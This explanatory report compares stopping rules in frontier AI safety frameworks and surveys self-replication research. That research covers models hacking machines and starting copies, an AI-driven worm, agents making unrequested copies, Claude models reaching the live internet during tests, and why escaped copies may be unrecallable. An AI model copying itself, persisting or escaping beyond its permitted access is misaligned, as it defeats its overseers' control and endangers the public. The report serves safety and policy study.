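# Red lines and graduated response in frontier AI safety frameworks, and the case for a pause at self-replication

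## What is the difference between a red line and a graduated response?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publicly states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has one. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which the developer has to act. A common threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

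Frameworks differ over what the developer must do at a threshold. A red line is a threshold that, once crossed, triggers a fixed halt or ban without anyone weighing the harms and benefits again. In a graduated response, the measures become stricter as the model becomes more capable, and someone judges the risk before deciding whether work continues.

Self-replication is a good test case for comparing the two because people who favor quite different designs have considered it from early on. The term means a model's ability to get copies of itself running on other machines and keep them running without human help. It was one of two worked examples in the 2023 proposal that the frameworks grew out of. It also comes first in a list of red lines that *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) takes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists.

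### Where the frameworks came from

The proposal came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked each developer to write down what level of capability it could handle safely with its current safeguards, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep building or releasing more capable models until the safeguards improved. Safeguards here are any measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as security, monitoring, refusal training and limits on access. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, because if the tests were accurate, development would stop where dangerous capabilities appeared and continue where they did not. METR said it did not intend such policies to replace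 regulation.

Anthropic (2023) had published the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. Anthropic based the policy's structure on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Models at "AI Safety Level 2", which included the company's own models at the time, showed early signs of dangerous capabilities. Level 3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy, and had stricter security and release rules. Anthropic had not yet defined Level 4. The company's board had to approve any change to the policy.

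In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked the major companies to make "if-then" commitments, stating the specific safety measures they would take if they found specific "red-line capabilities" in their systems. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, gave the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release, development or both if it needs time to put them there. In a companion paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

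Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, signed voluntary commitments there, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. By December 2025, four more companies had signed and twelve developers had published frameworks, according to METR's periodically updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

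Frontier AI safety frameworks go by many names, including "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "safety and security framework", but their contents largely overlap. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) identifies four usual components: how the developer identifies risks, how it tests for them, which safeguards it will apply, and how it ensures that it follows its own policy. The paper also notes that no universal standard for acceptable risk exists, so each developer sets its own. The lack of a shared standard matters more for some stopping rules than for others.

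### The five parts of a stopping rule

A rule for stopping work on a dangerous model has a trigger, an action, a scope (which activities stop), a decision-maker and a resumption condition. Many published rules don't specify one or two of these. Two rules that sound alike can differ in any of them.

The trigger is the event that sets the rule off. It may be a capability ("the model can replicate itself") or a test result ("the model completed the replication test"), but a test result may not reflect the model's capability. A model may fail a test that it would have passed with better prompting or tools, or pass one because it memorised similar tasks in training. Bengio and colleagues conclude that decisions which depend on a model staying below a red line need large safety margins. Karnofsky describes such a margin as a "buffer", where the rule takes effect when tests suggest that the capability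 is near, before anyone has clearly shown that it is present. A yellow line also provides a margin, as an earlier warning level that triggers closer testing or stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing threshold definitions as largely qualitative.

The action is whatever the developer must do next: stop, add safeguards, assess the risk, destroy the model, or some mixture of these.

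If the action includes a stop, the rule also has to specify which activity stops. A developer can stop training, internal use or public release while carrying on with the others. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, nine contained conditions for halting release and eight contained conditions for halting development, but only six companies had both. The choice of activity matters a lot for self-replication. A ban on release does much more to keep a terrorist from getting advice from a chatbot than to keep a model from copying itself out of the developer's computers while employees are still training or testing it.

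Someone then has to decide whether the trigger has occurred and, later, whether work may resume. In most frameworks the company makes both decisions, and critics objected to this from the beginning. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on extinction risk from advanced AI, argued that responsible scaling policies presume a model is safe until proven otherwise and let the company decide what level of risk is worth taking. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) make the narrower point that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety.

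The designs differ most in their resumption condition, which is what the developer must show before stopped work may restart. A rule can state this condition in advance, leave it to a later judgement, or allow no resumption at all.

### Four designs

Most proposals fit one of four designs. An outright ban and a halt are red lines. A rule to pause and then judge, and a rule to add safeguards without stopping, are graduated responses.

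| Design | At the trigger | Who can let work continue | Resumption condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Work on the model ends | Only whoever can change the ban | None |
| Halt until named safeguards exist | Work stops | Whoever checks the safeguards | Every safeguard on a list written in advance is in place |
| Pause-then-judge rule | Work stops for a time while the developer assesses the risk | Whoever the framework appoints to judge | A judgement that the risk is acceptable |
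| Added safeguards with no stop | Work continues while the developer strengthens its safeguards | Nobody has to | None needed |

Suppose a developer is halfway through training a model. The developer's testers put the model in a sealed test network and instruct it to get a copy of itself running on a second machine. The model copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it) and starts the copy, which keeps itself running with no human help. Under the developer's framework, the model has passed the self-replication test.

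Under an outright ban, the developer ends the training run that day, shuts down every running copy and deletes the weights or locks them away. Better security or a reassuring risk assessment later does not allow the run to resume. The team may train a different model, if it knows how to make one without the ability. The company could restart the old run only if it wrote the ban itself, not if the ban is in a law or treaty. The red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety are bans of this kind. *Towards AI-45° Law* treats them as marking outcomes that could be irreversible and catastrophic, and the scientists who drew them wanted both governance and technical methods to ensure that no system crosses them. A drafter still has to decide whether the ban covers the ability to replicate or only the act, since the Tuesday test shows the ability but no copy has left the developer's systems.

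On Tuesday evening, a halt until named safeguards exist looks much the same, with training stopped and the weights in the company's most secure storage. Over the month it looks quite different, because engineers have a list of safeguards to complete. For self-replication, METR's proposal would put information security at the top of the list, strong enough to stop thieves from taking the weights and possibly to stop the model from getting out by itself. Training restarts when an official or an auditor confirms that the list is complete, without judging whether the risk is worth taking. The halt lasts as long as the work takes, even if that is two years. Karnofsky's example about weapons advice is of this type and is stricter than people sometimes remember. A developer that cannot meet the security condition "should not deploy or even store" the model. He adds that this probably means pausing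 development at the first warning signs, which in the self-replication example would mean stopping some weeks before Tuesday.

With a pause-then-judge rule, training also stops on Tuesday, but no list exists. Over the next month the testers rerun the test under harder conditions, work out how the model managed it, and estimate what a copy could do outside. They then report to whoever the framework appoints, most likely the company's executives. Those judges may order new safeguards, abandon the model, or restart training with nothing changed because they find the risk tolerable. Alaga and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as one where the developer pauses and reassesses how to make the system safe before going further. This lets the judges use what they learned during the month, which a list written two years earlier could not have included, but they may also be the people who most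 want the model finished.

If the framework only calls for added safeguards, training continues, so nobody has to authorise a restart. The security team restricts access to the weights and sets up closer monitoring, then adds the remaining safeguards over the month while the model goes on gaining capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of such an if-then commitment, in which the developer will implement enhanced security, controls on release and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices with weapons of mass destruction. As worded, the example does not require a stop. Under this design, a false alarm disrupts the developer's work very little. The danger is that, in the weeks between the test and the completed safeguards, a model that can replicate is running behind protections that its developer already considers inadequate.

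### Where the designs shade into each other

The boundaries between these responses are not sharp. A halt works like a ban if it requires a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. For an AI that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so bring such an AI sooner, METR suggested that a developer might commit to an "indefinite pause" until safeguards caught up, which could require major advances in basic science. If the required safeguards already exist, however, the halt can end almost immediately.

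A pause-then-judge rule can also be strict or loose, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues want developers to make "safety cases", structured arguments with falsifiable claims and evidence that a system will not cross certain red lines, with governments setting the risk thresholds. Requiring a safety case before training restarts would be close to imposing a halt, while allowing a restart after an afternoon's meeting would constrain developers very little. A framework can also use different designs at different levels of risk. OpenAI's first framework held back release at one level and further development at a higher one.

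Red lines and graduated responses differ in degree, according to how much the developer decides in advance. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that interviewees were split on red lines for AI that does AI research autonomously. A former researcher at a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another participant thought that the more concrete a line becomes, the less closely it matches the risk that prompted it, and a third worried that lines drawn too early would hinder beneficial work. I expect the mismatch to be smaller for self-replication, because a tester can observe whether a copy is running on a second machine far more easily than whether research has sped up dangerously.

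### What writers have meant by "pause"

Much of the early argument about these policies concerned the word "pause", which writers used for different designs. Anthropic's 2023 announcement said that its policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safeguards fall behind. Training would then resume once the missing safeguards were in place. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic instead promised to pause scaling "and/or delay the deployment of new models", so delaying a release might be enough.

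METR used "pause" in more than one sense on a single page. Besides the indefinite pause for extreme capabilities, it discussed what a developer should do if self-replication arrived before strong enough security or other means of containment. "Decisive action" could then mean confining the model to extremely secure settings "and/or" pausing development to concentrate on analysing and reducing the risk. The "and" reading is a pause-then-judge rule, but the "or" reading lets the developer choose the secure settings and keep training, so the founding text did not commit anyone to a halt at self-replication.

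Other people used "pause" to mean that everyone stops now, whatever the tests show. METR revised its text a month after publication because readers worried that it was presenting conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that could be achieved globally and reliably. *Responsible Scaling Policies*, an index of forum posts kept by elifland (2023), includes posts on both sides of the disagreement, such as "RSPs are pauses done right" and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong".

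The meaning of "if-then" has broadened in the same way. Karnofsky's formula calls for delay only if the safeguards would otherwise be late. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* uses a stricter definition, under which development or release must halt until the safeguards are in place. It argues that models have already done, or nearly done, what a cautious person in 2020 would have chosen as triggers, and that companies should therefore pause development now.

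The term "red line" is also an unreliable guide to what a rule requires. Alaga and colleagues use it for a threshold at which the developer pauses and reassesses, which is a graduated response by this report's definitions. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, welcomed the Seoul commitments as an agreement to set red lines, by which she meant points where development becomes unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". In the same UK government release, Yoshua Bengio praised the companies for promising to halt dangerous models "until they can make them safe". The text the companies signed, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more permissive than Bengio's description suggests. It says that "in the extreme" a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below its threshold, but the company chooses the threshold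 and may continue whenever its own assessment puts the remaining risk below it.

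## Can AI models replicate themselves yet?

As of October 2026, AI models can replicate themselves in test networks where researchers have removed most of the obstacles. No published experiment shows a model doing so from start to finish against ordinary defences, and none shows a leading closed model obtaining its own weights. A test's value as evidence of the danger depends on which parts of the task the researchers left to the model.

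### The stages of self-replication

The job has five stages:

- Obtaining the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. A closed model's weights sit on the developer's servers, and the model would have to get them past the developer's security.
- Obtaining computing power. The model needs hardware that can run a copy. It could rent this, if it had money and an account, or take over somebody else's.
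- Starting a working copy. The model has to install suitable software on the new hardware and load the weights, so that the copy can produce text and act.
- Staying in operation. The copy has to survive restarts, unpaid bills and administrators who notice it.
- Repeating the process. The copy has to do all of this again by itself. Otherwise the world has one extra copy and no spread.

A model can be good at some stages of self-replication and poor at others, so the benchmark *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades models on two scales, one for replicating and one for persisting.

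A model that usually passes each stage can still often fail the whole task. Suppose a model passes each of the five stages 90% of the time, and the stages are independent. It then completes all five in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of its attempts. To complete all five 90% of the time, it would need to pass each stage about 98% of the time. Real stages are not independent, and this usually lowers the model's chance of completing all five. A tester who examines one stage at a time normally starts each from a clean state, whereas a model doing the whole task has to work with the results of its earlier mistakes.

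With a 59% chance per attempt, the model succeeds at least once in three attempts about 93% of the time, provided that its failures don't alert anyone. The number of attempts also determines whether copies multiply. If every copy makes one attempt, it leaves 0.59 successors on average, and the line dies out after two or three copies, counting the original. With two attempts each, the average is 1.18 and the population can grow. So a fairly unreliable model could still spread if nobody shut its copies down quickly, while close monitoring of the network could cause even a much more reliable one to die out.

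Researchers also disagree about what has to be copied. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a study of 21 AI agents, requires a complete replica, including the weights, the surrounding program and the software needed to run them. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes agents that use a language model running elsewhere and only have to copy a few text files. The post considers it quite difficult for current frontier models to get their own weights out and run elsewhere, so it expects these lighter agents to be easier to produce, though more dependent on outside services. Several of the 2026 experiments fall between these definitions, because the model that did the work installed a different model on the new machine.

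### Tests from 2023 to 2025

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) reports an early set of tests by METR. METR built four simple agents, meaning language models connected to tools that let them act on a computer, and gave them twelve tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to unfamiliar obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, although they made some progress on harder ones. METR warned that the results could not rule out these abilities in the next generation of models.

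A year later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI models had already crossed the line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) noted that OpenAI and Google had rated their own flagship models at the lowest level of self-replication risk. The Fudan team tested two weaker open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, so their count measures its size.) Llama produced a separate running copy of itself in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%.

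The set-up made this much easier than escape. The researchers had downloaded the weights themselves, and the models did not have to pay for a machine or break into one. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a forum critique, objected that the team had run few trials, that the task was easy and that success on it fell short of the threshold METR had in mind. The objection seems right about the paper's title. Ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, so a test of an AI model needs to show whether it can deal with obstacles that nobody planned for, and this one contained few. It did show that starting a copy was no longer a serious barrier for models well behind the frontier.

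The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), tested many more models, including several sizes and versions from each family to see how the ability changes with scale and updates. Each model ran inside the same supporting program, which let it type commands into an operating system and repeat a cycle of planning, acting and checking the result until it finished. According to the abstract, 11 of 32 systems replicated, though the methods section gives the total as 30 models from eight families. One of the systems that replicated has only 14 billion parameters, so it can run on hardware that many people own.

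The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took the opposite approach and tested the parts of self-replication separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) describes 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, getting model weights out, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there. The paper's abstract covers five models, and the institute's blog post covers seven. The models did consistently well at obtaining computing power, for example at navigating a server rental company's website. They struggled to copy themselves onto the servers and to keep their access. In one of the hardest tasks, an agent had to deploy copies of itself across a network, and a copy then had to do the same.

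UK AISI ran the tests in a sealed environment and, where possible, simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers. A model that does well with a simulated cloud provider may still fail with a real one that checks customers' identities or investigates odd accounts. According to the institute, a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that can do all of them may still fail to replicate. RepliBench is therefore better suited to showing that a model is safe than to showing that it has crossed a red line.

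The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) later found that success on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. This is the clearest published trend on the subject, but 60% is a score on component tasks, not the chance of a complete replication. If a model succeeded at each of five independent stages 60% of the time, it would complete all five in about 8% of attempts. At 90% per stage, it would do so in about 59%, so the chance of finishing can rise steeply once the component scores are high.

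### Break-ins and worms in 2026

In the 2026 paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, each model had to break into a machine with one of four kinds of security weakness, then start a working copy there. The Fudan tests had not required a break-in. Qwen3.5, with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts. The newer, smaller Qwen3.6, with 27 billion, reached 33% using a single data-centre graphics chip. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%. A successful copy could then attack another target and produce further copies.

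Opus and GPT-5.4 copied Qwen's weights, not their own. They could install a model on a machine they had broken into, but the experiment did not test whether they could take their own weights from Anthropic or OpenAI. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that Palisade also told the models to replicate and made the targets vulnerable on purpose. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warns that before long "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI." Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects far less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

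Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow, built an AI-driven worm in 2026. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by copying itself. Conventional worms depend on weaknesses that their makers chose beforehand, so fixing those weaknesses stops them. This worm worked out a different approach for each machine it reached. It ran open-weight models on the machines it had captured, so it supplied its own computing power. It spread on a test network that included Linux machines, Windows machines and small connected devices.

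### Anthropic's study of small models on cheap devices

Captured machines with good graphics chips are valuable, and their owners tend to watch them. On 12 October 2026 two members of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, examined whether a replicator could do without them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, concluded that small models "may be months away" from replicating on devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Press coverage tended to merge several separate experiments, which used different models:

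| Experiment | Model | Result | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model on cheap devices | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | Ran across 15 Android television boxes | Whether a model could find and take over the boxes |
| Setting up a model on varied hardware | Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | Worked on 8 of 9 hardware types | Whether the model could gain access to the hardware |
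| Leaving notes for later copies | Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | Success at set-up rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation | Whether the gain carries over to the full process |
| Spreading through a network | GLM-5.2, 744 billion parameters | Reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and seven in the other | Whether a small model could do the same |

The network experiment comes closest to the whole process. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and placed an agent on one of them, with instructions to spread. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step unaided. However, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the eight machines could not hold it. On each of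 them it installed a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The models small enough to fit on the machines could not complete the whole process.

The researchers had also removed the access controls, leaving the machines open to anyone who connected. Anthropic called this an "upper bound on real-world success", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026). Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed it had not demonstrated a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

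The claim about "months" rests on a projection. Zhou and Freeman used the rate at which small models have improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate that a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. This assumes that models with the same score are equally good at replicating, which is uncertain because replication requires many steps in a row with few mistakes. Zhou and Freeman found that small models can do many of the steps but make errors when they put them together. The improvement from notes suggests one way around this weakness, since a later copy can avoid an earlier copy's mistakes without anyone retraining the model.

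Speed is also an obstacle. The television boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Anthropic estimates that at that rate the smaller Qwen model would need 28 to 51 hours to set up one new working model, and Gemma would need 71 to 150. Anthropic also considered a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that grew to more than two million. With 15 devices per model, the fleet could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, but their combined output would only match that of about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

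Tom's Hardware calculates that a single agent would need about 6,300 years to infect two million devices, even at the fastest set-up speed. The work could go much faster than that, because every new copy would join in. Going from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings. If each doubling took as long as Anthropic's estimate for setting up Gemma, this would take between seven and fifteen weeks, on the generous assumptions that no set-up failed and nobody interfered. The small reward in computing power seems a better reason for doubt than the time needed.

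### Was the October warning exaggerated?

In a Reuters report that the Otago Daily Times published as *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's post an "interesting technical paper" with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". He said that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis. Anthropic has commercial reasons to publicise what AI can do, and Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* notes that the company filed to sell its shares to the public soon after the post. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, told Engadget he thought Anthropic was more likely to be motivated by fear of reckless competitors than by marketing.

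Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports more specific criticisms from Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ. He pointed out that Anthropic's own testing software launched the agents, the researchers told the agents to spread, and the target machines required no login. Kurtzer concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate the headline's claim. His criticism is fair for the small models, which did not complete the process. The missing login also matters a great deal for any estimate of real-world success. The instruction to spread matters less, because testing whether a model can do something requires asking it to.

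Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied worms since the early 2000s, disputes the word "self-replicating". A worm puts an exact copy of itself on each machine, and that copy starts work independently. Splitting one model across many devices is "not full propagation", he told Engadget. He expects a real AI botnet (a network of hijacked devices under common control) to put a small coordinating program on most machines and take its instructions from elsewhere in the network. Bailey still believes self-replicating models are coming, and that they will mainly change the economics of attacks by automating the work people now do to adapt malicious software to new devices.

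Others took the warning more seriously. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worried that a worm could improvise ways to take over devices, and that a system spread over many devices might have no single place to shut it down. Canal disagreed with Anthropic only on timing and would have put the point of serious worry around the summer of 2027. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the scenario was worth considering after three months of revelations about rogue AI activity. But she treated it as hypothetical and said of its likelihood, "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

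Much of this disagreement is about how closely an open test machine resembles a real target. On a simplified network, no owner unplugs a slow device, no defender isolates an infected one, no software update fixes a weakness during the attempt, and no one watches the traffic. Tom's Hardware expects the activity would be very easy to detect, because it would involve moving files of several gigabytes between devices and constant communication between the parts of a divided model.

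Those omissions probably invalidate the comparison for a company's servers, but they matter less for off-brand television boxes. Conventional malware has already captured more than two million devices in the Kimwolf network, and in 2016 a botnet called Mirai, made up of routers and cameras, knocked Amazon, PayPal and other large sites offline for many users. Software can therefore already get onto badly protected household devices. The main thing still to be demonstrated is that a model small enough to run on them can complete the whole process reliably, and faster than people can remove it.

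### Ability, inclination and opportunity

Nearly all of these experiments measured ability, which is what a model can do when told to. A high ability score doesn't show the model's inclination, which is how readily it replicates without being asked. It also doesn't show whether the model would have the opportunity it needs to replicate, such as access to weights, a network connection and a machine within reach.

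Two studies from 2025 examined whether AI agents are inclined to copy themselves. In the first, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory put agents in charge of services on a working cluster, a group of servers that share jobs. Without mentioning replication in the instructions, the researchers gave the agents realistic reasons to make copies, such as sustained heavy demand or scarce resources, and observed whether they did so. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* used a similar design with its 21 agents. It measured how often each agent made too many copies and how many extra it made, then combined the results into a risk score that did not depend only on whether the agent completed its task. It reports that the risk was widespread but depended heavily on the circumstances and varied between models.

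These results show that agents make copies without an explicit request, but they are weaker evidence that agents would try to escape. An agent responsible for keeping a busy service running has an ordinary reason to start more copies, and if it starts too many, it may simply have misjudged how many it needed. The Shanghai report describes the behaviour as "autonomous intent", but the experiment recorded only what the agents did, which could have several causes. In a stronger test, the agent would have no work-related reason to make copies and could only put them somewhere it had no permission to use.

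A model's opportunity to replicate itself depends on the developer's precautions as well as on the model. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models reached the live internet during security evaluations. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some of the relevant records, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, was not discovered until August. A developer cannot safely assume that a dangerous model has no opportunity to replicate just because the test environment was meant to be sealed.

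An accidental outbreak would require a model to have the ability, inclination and opportunity to replicate, but in a deliberate one, a person running an open-weight model can supply the instruction and the internet connection. Experts who spoke to Live Science about the Palisade results were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about models acting on their own. Training a model to refuse doesn't help much, since users can strip such safeguards from published weights, and Canal told Engadget that there is "nothing robust so far" to prevent this. Ability is therefore the main thing open-weight models still lack. If a closed model in its developer's hands became able to replicate, a lack of inclination or opportunity would still provide some protection, but developers know much less about how to measure these than how to measure ability.

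## Why stop at self-replication before judging the risk?

Companies usually assess a risk before they pay to reduce it. Some people think this order is unsafe once a model can replicate itself, and that work should stop before anyone has assessed the danger. Their argument has four premises:

1. Once copies of a model are running outside its developer's control, people may never be able to shut them all down.
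2. The number of copies can grow while people deliberate.
3. Further training and testing can themselves give the model its chance to escape.
4. A developer can reverse a stop, but nobody may be able to reverse an escape.

If these premises are true, the developer should stop first and judge the risk afterwards. That supports a temporary pause for judgment as much as a halt, because work stops on the first day under both. The case for a halt also needs the premise that the people who judge a month later whether it is safe to restart are likely to get it wrong, perhaps because they lack evidence or want the model finished.

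### Could anyone recall the copies?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that could make governments lose their ability to restrain AI, and rates how easily people could undo each one. He puts the release of autonomous models in the worst category, "almost impossible". One reason is that running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

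Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that no developer can yet prove to outsiders that it has deleted a model. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves snapshots, so an inspector cannot tell whether any copy is unaccounted for. Copies on strangers' machines would be even harder to trace. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or disrupting electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He thinks even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded.

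The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) treats the two cases separately. Where recovery is possible but costly, responders first contain the system by cutting off the data centres, networks or power it depends on. They must then remove it before lifting the restrictions, or the outbreak can restart. Removal may be the harder step, because a system working against them could leave dormant copies on scattered devices.

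Nobody has had to try any of this against a replicating AI model, so the first premise rests on reasoning about software and networks. The premise is only that recall *may* be impossible.

### Illustration 1: copies that double during a review (invented numbers)

Suppose that one copy escapes and the number of copies doubles every three days. The developer notices at once and starts a review that takes six weeks. Six weeks is 42 days, or 14 doublings, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 copies when the review ends. If the review had taken three weeks, there would have been 128.

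Suppose that defenders remove a share *r* of the copies in every three-day period. The expected number of copies is then multiplied by 2(1 − *r*) each period. If the defenders remove 40% each time, the expected number grows by a factor of 1.2 per period and reaches about 13 by the end of the review. If they remove 60%, the factor is 0.8, and the outbreak has less than a 5% chance of lasting until the review ends. Starting to remove copies on the first day could therefore achieve more than a faster review would.

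The illustration's doubling time of three days is long compared with the time needed to make a copy. In the experiments behind *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, one replication took 30 to 60 minutes. The paper compares that time with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, a figure from the security firm Mandiant. At the illustration's rate, one copy would become about ten in ten days.

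The doubling would eventually stop, however. The models in those experiments needed servers with powerful graphics chips, and the paper suggests that finding reachable, vulnerable ones would probably be the main obstacle in the real world. If only 2,000 such servers existed, the copies would run out of new ones after about 33 days.

When a model first passes a replication test, there are normally no copies outside the developer's control. Because copies can make more copies, a mistake at this point becomes harder to correct over time. If the developer carries on and discovers six weeks later that it was wrong, there may be thousands of copies that pausing could have prevented, and stopping the training run won't remove them.

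### Danger from the work itself

To test whether a model can replicate itself, researchers have to give it tools, a network and a second machine. If the test environment leaked, as Anthropic's did, the model would have most of what it needed to escape.

Further training is also dangerous because it produces a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of slowing AI development, calls this "step hazard" and distinguishes it from "state hazard", which builds up with every month that a model of a given ability is in use. A pause in development removes step hazard for as long as it lasts, but state hazard continues to build up. A developer that stops a training run while its employees go on using the half-trained model has therefore dealt with only part of the danger. If it learns nothing during the pause, it later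 faces the same step hazard as before and has added some weeks of state hazard.

The third premise also creates a problem for people who rely on it. If testing is dangerous, a strict halt would have to stop the tests that could show whether new safeguards work. The review in a pause-then-judge rule consists largely of such tests, so a workable rule would have to allow some testing during the stop, under tighter security than when the model first passed.

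### What a stop preserves

Economists since Arrow and Fisher (1974) have recognized that when one option is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the other option open has a value of its own. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) applies this idea to a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Restraint now preserves the option of halting later if people learn that they should not go further. But in the paper's model, people learn by developing the technology as well as by waiting, and stopping gives up what they would learn from development.

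Irreversibility is a reason for caution, but how strong a reason depends on the costs and on what there is to learn. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) examines when the prospect of learning more should make someone more cautious now. It concludes that this holds for every kind of information only under what appears to be a restricted class of preferences.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) also limits the principle to harm that spreads and causes irreversible, widespread damage. For local harm, ordinary methods of weighing risks are adequate because a miscalculation can do only limited damage. Copies that make further copies clearly spread, but whether the damage would also be irreversible depends on the first premise.

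### Illustration 2: the price of a pause (invented numbers)

Suppose a six-week pause costs *C* = $200 million in lost work, and an irreversible escape would do *L* = $100 billion of damage. Without the pause, the escape will happen with probability *p*. If the pause would certainly prevent it, pausing is worth the money when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* is above *C*/*L* = 0.2%, or one in 500.

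If responders can remove the escaped copies, the damage is much smaller, say $2 billion including the clean-up. The break-even probability is then 10%. Nobody would know beforehand whether removal would work. If it works with probability *q*, the expected damage is $(2*q* + 100(1 − *q*)) billion.

| Chance that responders can remove the copies | Expected damage from an escape | Probability of escape at which the pause pays |
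|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 billion | 0.2% |
| 90% | $11.8 billion | 1.7% |
| 99% | $2.98 billion | 6.7% |
| 100% | $2 billion | 10% |

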